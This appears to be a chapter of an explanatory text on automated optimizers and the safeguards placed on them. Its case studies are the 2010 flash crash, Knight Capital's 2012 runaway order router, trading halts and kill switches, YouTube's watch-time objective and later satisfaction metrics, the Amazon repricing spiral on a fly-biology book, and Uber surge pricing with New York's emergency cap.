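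High-frequency traders were never likely to fill that gap. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade that more than 15,000 accounts made in the main E-mini contract over four days. They classed the 16 most active short-term accounts as high-frequency traders, using only their behavior before May 6. These accounts handled about a third of the volume on the three earlier days, but their combined holdings never exceeded about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, a small fraction of the 75,000 for sale.

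The high-frequency traders did not significantly change their trading pattern as prices fell. On May 6, as on the three days before, they tended to buy in the seconds when prices rose and sell in the seconds when prices fell. The slower market makers did change their behavior. Shortly before the pause, the high-frequency traders quickly sold about 2,000 contracts that they had accumulated earlier, and the price dropped further. The market makers held theirs until after the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues do not draw causal conclusions from these correlations, because prices and holdings affect each other. Still, the high-frequency traders very probably made the fall worse, because they sold into a falling market and their reselling raised the volume that set the algorithm's pace.

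The crash did not require a malfunction. The high-frequency firms traded for profit, but they also capped their holdings. As in August 2007, this precaution was sensible for each firm but left few buyers when everyone wanted to sell. The program that started the sequence had a task with a defined end but no limit on price. The crash is therefore poor evidence that a defined end makes a program safe, and only partial evidence against maximizing profit.

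Five years after the crash, CFTC (2015) accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his home in London, of spoofing, which means misleading other traders with orders one intends to cancel. His program placed four to six very large sell orders at once and moved them as the price moved, so that they stayed visible but at least three price levels away from a likely sale. The program ran for more than two hours before the crash on May 6, and the CFTC estimated that it put close to $200 million of pressure on prices.

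In a settlement announced by the CFTC (2016), Sarao admitted manipulating the E-mini's price on at least 12 days, including May 6. He also pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and his illicit gains were at least $12.8 million (Department of Justice, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*). He had spent four months in a London jail, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after what prosecutors described as extraordinary cooperation (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

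Sarao could have manipulated the price that day without causing the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, analyzed the full list of buy and sell orders to the millisecond. They found the imbalance that Sarao's orders would have created, but imbalances so far from the current price had little or no relationship to later prices. They judged it "highly unlikely" that he caused the crash and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They could not rule out that some trading program reacted to his orders, because nobody outside the firms knows how those programs worked.

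Aldrich and colleagues also questioned the role of the five-second pause in the recovery. During the crash, reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had been arriving later and later. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be labelled as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have returned because they could trust their data again. Aldrich and colleagues called this explanation preliminary, and the pause may still have been necessary for the recovery. But because the labels are another possible explanation, this one well-timed pause is weak evidence for pauses in general.

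### Knight Capital, August 1, 2012

Two years later, an accident left a program at Knight Capital with no point at which it would stop. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router took large "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to the exchanges until it had filled each parent. This account comes from the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

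The router still contained code for a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had included a counter that stopped it once it had bought or sold enough. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused the old signal for switching Power Peg on. A technician failed to install the software on one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

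On August 1, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth server, the signal started Power Peg. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but that information never reached the router, so Power Peg sent child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 customer orders, the router made more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stocks it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. It lost more than $460 million.

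Starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled," but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them before trading began at 9:30. Knight had no written procedure for such an emergency. Its engineers tried to fix the router while it was still connected to the market, and one attempt made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

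Knight checked orders before they reached its router but did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million position limit, but no software blocked new orders when the account passed it. At an even pace, the positions would have grown by about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic block would have taken effect almost at once. Knight relied on employees to watch a screen that did not display the limits and that fell behind when trading was heavy.

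Power Peg was not maximizing profit or any other quantity. A profit-maximizing strategy with the same fault and the same missing block might have done less damage, because its losses could have led it to stop trading. A finishing point protects against runaway behavior only while the code that detects it works, whereas a separate limit on orders or positions does not depend on that code.

### Limits on brokers, stocks and whole markets

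The SEC already had a rule against failures like Knight's. It had proposed the market access rule in January 2010, before the flash crash, and adopted it that November. The rule requires a broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and any order that would take the broker or a customer past a preset credit or capital threshold. If a customer's threshold is $50 million and its existing orders total $49.5 million, the broker's software must reject another $1 million order before it reaches the exchange. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

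The rule had applied to Knight since July 2011 but did not prevent the loss. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight, which settled for $12 million. Knight had already lost $460 million, and that loss gave brokers a stronger reason to improve their controls than the fine did. Knight merged with a competitor the year after the loss.

Other limits apply to everyone who trades a stock. In 2013 US exchanges introduced limit up-limit down, which sets a moving band around each stock's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies the band is 5% either way for most of the day. If Accenture has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42, so a one-cent sale is impossible. If sellers are offering shares at $38 and the market stays at that limit for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for at least five minutes. The band falls as the average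 falls, so a stock can still lose half its value in a day, though not in three minutes.

Market-wide circuit breakers stop trading in all US stocks at once. Before 2013, the lowest threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow, which the flash crash did not reach. The exchanges replaced the old thresholds with falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500, measured from the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. stops trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. At its lowest on May 6, 2010, the S&P 500 was down more than 8%, so the new rule would have stopped the whole market.

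The European Union also regulates the trading programs themselves. Since January 2018, a law known as MiFID II has required firms that use algorithms to trade to have a kill switch, which can immediately cancel all their outstanding orders on every exchange. Firms must test each algorithm before use and after any substantial change, and show each year that their systems can handle twice their recent peak number of messages. The detailed rules also require a limit on how many times a strategy may repeat without human approval, a check suited to faults like Knight's. Once the limit is reached, the system must switch the strategy off until a designated person restarts it.

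A kill switch cancels orders but does not undo trades. If Knight had used one after ten minutes, it would still have had to sell a large portfolio it had never wanted. Someone must also recognize the problem and be willing to stop a system that might be making money, which is why automatic limits matter more when trading is fast. (Some recent proposals would extend the kill switch from single firms to AI agents across a whole market.)

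### What happened when the halts came

The price bands had their hardest test on the morning of August 24, 2015. Chinese shares had slumped overnight, and US stocks opened sharply lower. SEC staff later counted 1,278 trading halts in 471 securities that day. Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of stocks and have shares that trade like a company's.

Normally traders keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings. If the holdings are worth $100 and the fund trades at $95, a trader can buy the fund and sell the stocks short for a nearly certain $5 profit. That morning many stocks opened late or were halted, so traders couldn't work out what the holdings were worth or sell them. Some stopped trading, and several large funds fell by 20% or more while the stocks they held fell far less.

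The halts then slowed the correction. When a fund reopened at too low a price, the software set the new band around that price, so a rapid recovery could trigger another halt. Investors whose stop-loss orders sold at the bottom lost money, even though the fund's holdings had barely changed in value. The bands had prevented one-cent trades, but they were based on recent prices, which were often a poor guide to the funds' value that morning.

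The market-wide circuit breaker was not triggered. The largest S&P 500 fund was briefly down more than 7%, but the index itself was not, partly because it still used Friday's closing prices for stocks that had not opened. The exchanges later changed the reopening process so that other exchanges must wait for a security's listing exchange to reopen it. Previously, they could resume after ten minutes and trade at prices that no auction had set.

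A trading halt may also hasten the fall it is meant to stop. Traders who expect a market to close may sell early to avoid being locked in, and their sales push prices closer to the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's experience in January 2016 looks like an example. Its new circuit breaker stopped trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On January 4, its first day, the market fell 5%, reopened after the halt, and reached 7% within minutes. On January 7, the market hit both thresholds in less than half an hour after opening. Regulators suspended the system that night.

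The thresholds were so close together that anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry. But Chinese investors were also reacting to bad news, and the two episodes cannot show how far prices would have fallen without the rule.

The US market has a wider gap between thresholds, and its record is better. In March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread, the S&P 500 fell to the first threshold, 7%, on four days, but did not reach the second, 13%, on any of them. A strong magnet effect should have carried at least one of those falls to the second threshold. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. Its members had helped design the system, and there was no comparable market without halts, so this is moderate evidence at best.

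Evidence on single stocks gives less support to the idea that pauses calm people down. In *How Effective Are Trading Pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) studied the pauses that US exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They found that pauses tended to interrupt price trends and helped traders find a new price, but that volatility and trading costs rose afterwards. Traders also behaved differently when they expected a pause. A pause therefore seems to work mainly by giving people time to revise their orders, and it disadvantages those who need to trade immediately.

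Pre-trade limits have failed since Knight as well. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. According to the UK's regulators, the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The remaining $189 billion, still thousands of times the intended amount, went to an execution algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader canceled the order. Prices dropped briefly in several European markets. The trader had been able to dismiss a warning, and no control rejected the whole order.

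All the main limits remain in force in 2026. The SEC made the price bands permanent in 2019 and the market-wide circuit breakers permanent in 2022, the market access rule applies to brokers, and the EU requires testing and kill switches. US futures traders, whose market was at the center of the flash crash, have no equivalent federal requirement. The CFTC proposed one in 2015 but withdrew it in 2020 after trading firms objected, and instead adopted broad principles that leave the choice of controls largely to the exchanges.

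## YouTube's watch-time objective, 2012 to 2019

YouTube can't directly measure how much viewers value what they watch, so it relies on a proxy, which it has changed several times. Its software maximized clicks in 2011 and viewing time from March 2012. YouTube later added survey answers to the objective and began to demote conspiracy theories. Critics say the watch-time system led ordinary viewers toward extremism, but studies of real viewers mostly do not support this.

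### From clicks to minutes

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011. According to Business Insider, the team used machine learning to maximize clicks, and views rose sharply. But users often hopped from one video to the next without finishing any. *On YouTube's recommendation system*, a 2021 post by Goodrow, gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on a promising thumbnail, finds someone in a bedroom talking about the match, and tries again. Under the old objective, four disappointing clicks counted for more than one click on the right video. Maximizing clicks thus rewarded clickbait, a problem that the watch-time objective was meant to fix.

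In September 2011, Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time." He describes the resulting argument in *Stretch*, a chapter he and Susan Wojcicki, later YouTube's chief executive, contributed to John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*. He asked colleagues to imagine two videos about tying a bow tie. One teaches it in a minute, while the other takes ten, is full of jokes and may not teach it at all. Google's search engineers wanted to rank the short one first. Goodrow wanted the long one first, arguing that people who watch for longer are happier. That is plausible for someone with time to spare, but less so for someone in a hurry.

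YouTube began optimizing its recommendations for watch time on March 15, 2012. In a post to creators that year, YouTube said it now suggested videos that would increase a viewer's total time on the site, including time spent on later videos. It soon extended the change to search.

Views immediately fell by 20%, while watch time rose as intended. Ads ran only before videos, so fewer views meant fewer ads, and Goodrow had warned that YouTube would lose significant revenue at first.

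### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, YouTube's leaders set a company goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, ten times the 2012 level. According to The Information, employees heard that this goal mattered more than any other metric, including revenue. YouTube reached it in the fall of 2016, and Goodrow (2017) announced it the following February in *You know what's cool?*

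Much of the growth came from small improvements. In 2016 alone, engineers found around 150 changes, some of which added as little as 0.2% to watch time. Even if each had added only 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35%.

The billion hours was a target YouTube could reach, while the ranking software's objective was open-ended. Both called for the same behavior until YouTube reached the target. Goodrow had checked the watch-time graph every day for more than three years, and he stopped checking it the day after he saw that YouTube had reached a billion hours.

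Goodrow writes that once the target was in place, his team never did anything without measuring the effect on watch time. Wojcicki, who took over in 2014, calls the goal "a religion" at YouTube and says she feared it could be harmful if badly managed.

YouTube did accept some losses in watch time. When it stopped recommending lurid tabloid-style videos, such as one whose thumbnail showed a baby in a pot on a stove, watch time was down by half a percent after three weeks. By three months it was higher than before. Even a company that cared only about watch time would have been wrong to reverse the change, but a three-week test alone would have led it to do so.

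### How the 2016 ranker predicted watch time

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) described the system YouTube was running by then. One neural network picked a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, and a second scored each candidate. The score was generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression (one showing of a recommendation, whether or not the viewer clicks on it).

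The engineers obtained this estimate by modifying logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose YouTube shows similar recommendations N times and viewers click k times. Ordinary logistic regression finds the probability p that best fits these records, which is the p that maximizes

k log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

The answer is p = k/N, the click rate. The engineers changed the weights so that a clicked impression counted once for every second the viewer then watched, while an unclicked one still counted once. If T is the total number of seconds watched, the method now maximizes

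T log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression, T/p − (N − k)/(1 − p), is zero when

p/(1 − p) = T/(N − k)

The left-hand side is the odds. The right-hand side is almost the average watch time per impression, T/N, but it divides by the unclicked impressions rather than all impressions. *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation* (Zhan, Pei and colleagues, 2022) shows that the odds equal T/N divided by one minus the click rate.

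If 1,000 impressions produce 20 clicks and each click leads to 300 seconds of viewing, the total watch time T is 6,000 seconds. The learned odds are 6,000/980, or about 6.1, close to the true average of 6.0 seconds per impression. The model's p is about 0.86 and is no longer the probability of a click. A logistic model computes the logarithm of the odds, so the live system only has to take the exponential of the model's output to get an estimate in seconds.

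The table applies the formula to four invented videos, each with 1,000 impressions.

| Video | Clicks | Seconds watched per click | True average (seconds) | Learned odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading thumbnail | 100 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Ordinary video | 20 | 300 | 6.0 | 6.1 |
| Popular short clip | 100 | 60 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Long video for a few enthusiasts | 10 | 900 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

The watch-time ranker puts the video with the misleading thumbnail last, whereas a ranker that maximizes clicks would tie it with the popular clip for first. The approximation slightly favors videos with high click rates, as the two middle rows show, but the error is small when clicks are rare. The error matters more on apps that play videos full-screen without a click. When Zhan and colleagues adapted the method for the Chinese app Kuaishou, they counted the longest-watched 40% of views as clicks. This made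 the odds about 1.7 times too high, and they had to correct for it.

The last row shows a more important effect, in which the long video comes first even though 99% of the people who saw the recommendation ignored it. Zhan and colleagues found that Kuaishou's recommendations shifted steadily toward longer videos over 11 months. The model learned from what the app had already shown, so the shift reinforced itself. The researchers reduced the bias by comparing each video's watch time with that of other videos of similar length. YouTube's system may not have drifted in the same way. In 2012, YouTube told creators that padding a video might not help, because a longer video has more chances to lose its viewers.

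### The charge that watch time promoted extremism

Recommendations drive around 70% of YouTube views, according to Brookings, so a bias in the ranker could have a large effect. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made the best-known accusation of such bias in The New York Times in 2018. MediaWell's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine* summarizes her claim that YouTube kept people watching by steering them toward more and more extreme videos.

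Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had spent several months with the recommendation team, said in The Guardian's *'Fiction is outperforming reality'* (2018) that watch time had been the priority and everything else a distraction. He also suggested that people who come to believe other media are lying to them spend more time on YouTube, so recommending videos that make this claim helps a ranker maximize time on the site.

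Chaslot wrote a program that searched for a topic, opened a video and followed the chain of "up next" recommendations. Responsible Intelligent Systems (2017), a research blog at Utrecht University, reported early results in which 70% of the videos recommended after one about climate change called climate change a hoax, compared with 25% of the first 20 Google results. On the question of whether the Earth is flat or round, 90% of the recommended videos promoted a flat Earth.

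These counts are good evidence that YouTube's software was recommending many falsehoods, but much weaker evidence of what people saw. The program had no viewing history, whereas YouTube tailors recommendations to each user. Few people search for the shape of the Earth, and those who do may already be curious about the flat-Earth theory. The counts also cannot show what a ranker with a different objective would have recommended from the same videos.

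Bloomberg's April 2019 investigation, *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*, drew on interviews with current and former staff. According to Engadget's summary, *YouTube execs reportedly shrugged off warnings about toxic videos* (2019), scores of employees had raised concerns about false and inflammatory videos, and some had proposed changes to recommendations, but executives put engagement first. Boing Boing (2019) reported that Micah Schaffer, one of YouTube's earliest employees, said the company should never have let dangerous conspiracy theories become so dominant in its culture.

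The insiders' accounts offer evidence about why YouTube did not act sooner, which the audits can't provide. They fit what Wojcicki and Goodrow wrote about the billion-hour goal. But an employee who knows that managers rejected a proposal may not know how many viewers it would have affected.

YouTube replied that extreme content generally does not perform well on the site. Goodrow added in a 2021 post that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than round-Earth videos, and that YouTube loses money on such material because advertisers avoid it. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that conspiracy theories were unusually popular, but it doesn't answer Chaslot, because a personalized ranker chooses videos for each viewer, not for the average one. A video that bores almost everyone can still have the highest expected watch time for the few people who would watch it for an hour.

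### What real viewers watched

Studies of real viewers give less support to the accusation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2021) used the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, most of which predate YouTube's 2019 policy on conspiracy theories. Viewers of far-right videos were a small and stable share of the news audience. Their tastes on YouTube matched those elsewhere on the web, and they did not tend to move toward far-right videos as a session went on. The records included the pages people visited but not the recommendations they saw and ignored.

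Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) recorded YouTube's recommendations in volunteers' browsers in 2020. According to Pixel Envy's summary, *Nuance in the YouTube Rabbit Hole*, YouTube rarely suggested fringe videos to people who had shown little interest in them, and those people seldom followed the suggestions. People who already held bigoted views or followed fringe channels were far more likely to look for such videos or have YouTube recommend them. They often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other websites. Another study of real users, which its researchers describe for Brookings, found that YouTube did not lead the vast majority of them to extremist content, although it slightly narrowed the ideological range of what it offered.

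By 2020, YouTube had been demoting conspiracy theories for a year, so these two studies can't show that the earlier ranker was harmless. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' study is better evidence for the watch-time years. Its findings make it unlikely that recommendations turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, but they are compatible with a ranker that showed many more extremist videos to people already inclined toward them. A ranker that maximizes each person's expected watch time would probably do this.

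Exposure also does not necessarily change people's minds. Liu and colleagues (2025) had nearly 9,000 people use a site built to look like YouTube, with real videos and recommendations altered to be more balanced or more one-sided. Even heavily slanted recommendations had little effect on people's political opinions. However, the exposure was short, and years of daily viewing might have a larger effect.

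It is harder to tell how much the open-ended objective contributed, because YouTube has not published a comparison between its ranker and one that stops counting watch time above some level. Chaslot's mechanism requires only that a ranker reward watch time without accounting for whether videos are true, and a cap on the minutes counted would not have added a check for truth.

### The limits YouTube added

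YouTube began constraining what it recommended before it adopted watch time as its objective. In 2011 it built classifiers, programs that sort videos into categories, to find racy or violent videos and keep them out of recommendations. In 2016 it did the same for videos that might show children in risky situations.

YouTube later added surveys to correct for the flaws of watch time as a proxy. In his 2021 post, Goodrow admits that he has sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Most viewers never see or answer a survey, so YouTube trained a model to predict their ratings, and it tests the model on survey answers held out of the training data. According to *Stretch*, YouTube began using satisfaction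 in recommendations in 2015.

Ratings reduce regretted viewing, but longer videos keep their advantage. Suppose a ranker multiplied each video's expected minutes by the predicted chance of a high rating. A ten-minute video with an 80% chance would score 8 and a thirty-minute video with a 30% chance would score 9, so the longer video would rank first even though most people wouldn't rate it highly.

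*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube combined the different signals. The ranker predicts engagement, such as clicks and time spent. As a secondary objective, it also predicts satisfaction, such as likes, ratings and dismissals. It combines the predictions into one score using weights that engineers tuned by hand, as Facebook's staff did for its News Feed.

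In a live test, a new network design raised time spent on recommended videos by 0.45% and survey satisfaction by 3.07% compared with a smaller conventional network. A conventional network as large as the new one raised them by only 0.1% and 1.89%. Better predictions thus improved both measures. The results don't show how much watch time YouTube would give up for satisfaction when the two conflict, because YouTube did not publish the weights that determine this.

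Optimizing for viewer satisfaction could not solve the problem of conspiracy theories, because some viewers love them and any harm falls partly on other people. Goodrow concedes in his post that someone may be very satisfied by videos that say the Earth is flat.

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Human evaluators judge whether videos in a sample are inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful, with help from doctors and other experts on some subjects. A model trained on their judgments scores every video on the site, and YouTube demotes those classed as borderline, whatever their predicted watch time or satisfaction.

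Demotion works much like a constraint, although a demoted video can still appear in recommendations, and people can still find it through search, links and subscriptions. YouTube's stated goal is for recommendations of borderline videos to produce less than 0.5% of all views. On a service with a billion hours of viewing a day, 0.5% of viewing time would be 5 million hours.

YouTube reported that the policy cut US watch time on borderline videos by 70%, counting only recommended videos from channels the viewer did not subscribe to. The company chose the measure, defined "borderline" and did not publish the hours watched before or after. Still, a fall that large after a change to the ranking is good evidence that the ranking had caused much of that viewing. YouTube probably lost little from the change. By 2021, recommended borderline videos made up well under 1% of viewing, and many advertisers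 did not want to appear beside them.

Some other limits depend on viewers using YouTube's feedback buttons. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) tested these buttons by having accounts watch videos on a topic and then trying to remove that topic from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the homepage on average, but had little effect on those beside a playing video. In a survey of 300 American users, 44% did not know the button existed.

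In 2018, YouTube also introduced optional reminders to take a break, and it later turned them on by default for users under 18. Unlike a cap on viewing time, a reminder can be dismissed, and it does not change how YouTube ranks videos. Compulsive viewing has since become a bigger legal problem for YouTube than radicalization, and YouTube lost a jury verdict in 2026.

### What YouTube maximizes now

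By 2019, YouTube was working on a company metric called "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work, Fortune (2019) reported. YouTube uses such metrics to decide how to pay its staff as well as to rank videos.

Wu and colleagues give the most detailed recent account of the objective. Their 2024 ranker maximizes long-term satisfaction while keeping secondary rewards above minimum levels. Satisfaction has therefore moved from a secondary objective to the main one.

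The ranker also differs from the 2016 version in how it treats people who leave. For each video, it estimates the chance that a viewer who looks at the recommendation will click on it, the chance that the viewer will give up on the page, and the "lift," which is how much more future satisfaction a click would bring than giving up. The score is

click chance / (click chance + leaving chance) × lift

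A video with a 10% chance of a click, a 10% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 6 scores 3. A video with a 4% chance of a click, a 1% chance of driving the viewer away and a lift of 5 scores 4, so it ranks higher despite attracting fewer clicks.

The lift matters because someone who leaves one page may come back to YouTube through another and enjoy something there. When Wu and colleagues set the value of leaving to zero, satisfaction credited to recommendations on the watch page rose by 0.2%, but satisfaction across YouTube fell by 0.46%. The ranker was being credited with viewing that would have happened anyway, while reducing satisfaction elsewhere on the service.

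As of August 2026, the signals listed on Google's help page for creators include the average time viewers spend on a video, the average share of it they watch, likes, and post-viewing surveys. Using the share watched as well as the minutes offsets some of the advantage of long videos. Watch time is still a signal, but YouTube no longer describes it as the goal.

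## Runaway prices and surge caps, 2011 to 2019

Software that maximizes revenue should stop raising a price once it would lose more from customers who leave than it would gain from those who stay. Many sellers use simpler programs that follow a fixed rule without estimating revenue. In 2011, two such programs drove the price of a biology book on Amazon to $23.7 million. Uber's surge pricing responds to customers, but fares rose so steeply in storms and emergencies that Uber agreed to cap them.

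### The Making of a Fly

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54, but the two new copies cost more than $1.7 million each. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes how Eisen followed the two prices and worked out the rules behind them.

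Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

Since 1.268³ is about 2.04, the prices doubled roughly every three days. At that rate, a book that starts at $135 reaches $23.7 million after 51 rounds, or about seven weeks. Bordeebook's price peaked on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97, still 1.27 times profnath's.

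Each rule made some sense by itself. Profnath wanted to be the cheapest seller of a new copy, if only by a fraction of a percent. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book. It had excellent customer ratings, so it could list a copy at a markup and, if anyone ordered it, buy profnath's copy and ship it to the customer.

The rules were a substitute for a revenue goal, and they worked as long as the rival's price reasonably reflected the book's value. Neither program calculated what it would earn at the new price. A program that did would have stopped long before $23.7 million, where it could expect to earn nothing. The episode is therefore poor evidence against maximizing revenue. It does strongly support setting a maximum price, since a $1,000 limit on either program would have ended the climb from $135 in the ninth round.

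Similar rules can push a price toward zero. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) describes software that can keep a seller's prices, for example, $1 below rivals' prices. If two sellers each undercut the other by profnath's 0.17%, the price halves in about 200 rounds, which takes less than a day at one round every five minutes. Repricing tools therefore commonly let sellers set a minimum and a maximum price for each item. Sellers have more reason to worry about the minimum, because selling a $100 book for a dollar loses money immediately, while a book listed at a million dollars just doesn't sell.

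### The price that earns the most

Suppose that at a price of p dollars a seller finds 100 − p buyers. Revenue is then

R(p) = p(100 − p)

Revenue is zero when the price is zero and when it is $100, because nobody buys at $100. In between, the slope of revenue at price p is 100 − 2p, so revenue peaks at $50, where 50 buyers pay a total of $2,500. Raising the price to $60 would bring in $400 more from the 40 buyers who stay, but lose $500 from the ten who leave.

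The objective is still open-ended, but the best price lies inside the range, at what economists call an interior optimum, so "as much revenue as possible" does not mean "as high a price as possible". (Competition normally pushes prices lower still, although some pricing programs have learned to keep them high.)

The risk of losing sales protects buyers from high prices only to the extent that they can walk away. If a storm makes every buyer willing to pay twice as much, 100 − p/2 people will buy at a price of p dollars, and the price that brings in the most revenue doubles to $100. The seller serves the same 50 people at the same cost but collects $5,000 instead of $2,500. Laws against price gouging are aimed at this kind of increase.

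### How surge pricing works

At busy times, Uber's software multiplies the normal fare in an area by a number such as 1.8. *The Effects of Uber's Surge Pricing*, by Hall, Kendrick and Nosko, describes the early version of the system, in which the app showed riders this multiplier and they had to accept it before requesting a car. A higher fare leads some riders to wait or travel another way. Most of the increase goes to drivers, which gives them a reason to come to the area.

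The table shows a hypothetical hour after a concert. At a price multiplier of m, 400 − 100m people want a ride and drivers offer 100 + 100m rides.

| Multiplier | Rides wanted | Rides offered | Rides completed | Total fares (in normal fares) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 1.25 | 275 | 225 | 225 | 281 |
| 1.5 | 250 | 250 | 250 | 375 |
| 2 | 200 | 300 | 200 | 400 |
| 2.5 | 150 | 350 | 150 | 375 |

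Supply and demand balance at 1.5, which also produces the most rides. A program that maximized fares would choose 2, leaving a third of the available rides unused. Surge pricing, as Hall and colleagues describe it, aims for the balance, so its task has a finishing point, like that of the program that sold futures in the 2010 flash crash. But nothing in the task limits the price.

The table understates the harm of setting the price too low. When almost every car is busy, the nearest free one may be far away. Its driver then takes longer to reach the rider and completes fewer rides an hour, which can make the shortage worse. If a trip takes 15 minutes, lengthening the pickup from three minutes to 12 cuts the number of rides a driver can complete from 3.3 an hour to 2.2.

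### Who gains from surge pricing

A software fault let economists compare surges in demand with and without surge pricing. Early on January 1, 2015, one of the busiest times of the year, surge pricing stopped working across New York City for 26 minutes, and the multiplier fell from 2.7 to 1. Waits rose to eight minutes and 25% of requests went unfulfilled, according to Hall and colleagues. Surge pricing was working that March when a sold-out concert at Madison Square Garden ended and four times as many people as usual opened the app. The number of drivers in the area doubled, and the average wait was 2.6 minutes.

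The outage is better evidence than a comparison of busy and quiet nights because the fault was unrelated to demand. It mainly shows that low fares let riders use up the cars already on the road. The fault also stopped Uber from collecting data on drivers, so nobody can tell how many drivers went home. Hall and colleagues write that most riders were left without a ride, which is hard to reconcile with their figure of 25%. Two of the three researchers worked for Uber, and the third, an academic, received data from the company but no payment.

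There is better evidence that drivers follow high fares. *Surge Pricing Moves Uber's Driver-Partners*, a study that Uber published, used a different fault, which hid the map of surge areas from some drivers in ten cities. The study estimates that seeing the map accounted for between 10% and 60% of drivers' decisions about where to go. But drivers who move to a surge area leave another area, so this doesn't show that surge pricing increases the total number of drivers.

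Economists measure riders' benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay. *Ride-Hailing and Urban Transportation* reports that Cohen and colleagues estimated in 2016 that riders gained $1.60 of surplus for every dollar they spent on UberX, Uber's cheaper service, or about $6.8 billion across the United States in 2015. These figures measure the benefit of having UberX at all, not the benefit of surge pricing. The economists used changes in the surge multiplier only to estimate how many riders drop out as fares rise.

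Castillo (2025), in *Who Benefits from Surge Pricing?*, fitted a model of riders' and drivers' decisions to Uber's data from Houston in the spring of 2017 and used it to compare surge pricing with a single price level that Uber would choose for itself. He estimated that surge pricing made riders better off by 3.57% of gross revenue, with gains at every income level. It made drivers worse off by 0.98%, with the largest losses among those who worked long hours, and lowered Uber's current profits by 0.50%. A plausible reason for riders' gains is that a single price would have to be high enough to prevent shortages at busy times, so riders would overpay the rest of the time.

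If the last estimate is right, Uber was not using surge pricing to take as much money as it could from riders that spring. It may have accepted lower profits to grow or keep service reliable. But the loss is small and depends on the model, and an ordinary spring in Houston shows little about fares in a disaster.

### New York's formula

*Emergency in New York?* (Snyder, 2014) recounts how Uber raised its fares sharply during Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and critics accused it of price gouging. A New York law from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were soaring, forbids "unconscionably excessive" prices for essential goods and services during an abnormal disruption of the market. The law is hard to build into software because it gives no number for "excessive".

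In July 2014, Uber agreed with New York Attorney General Eric Schneiderman to cap its prices during emergencies. Uber would stay within the range of prices it had charged over the previous 60 days, excluding the three highest prices charged on different days, according to City AM's *Uber surge pricing curbed by New York attorney general*. If the highest multipliers on separate days were 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8. Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reported that the agreement ran for three years.

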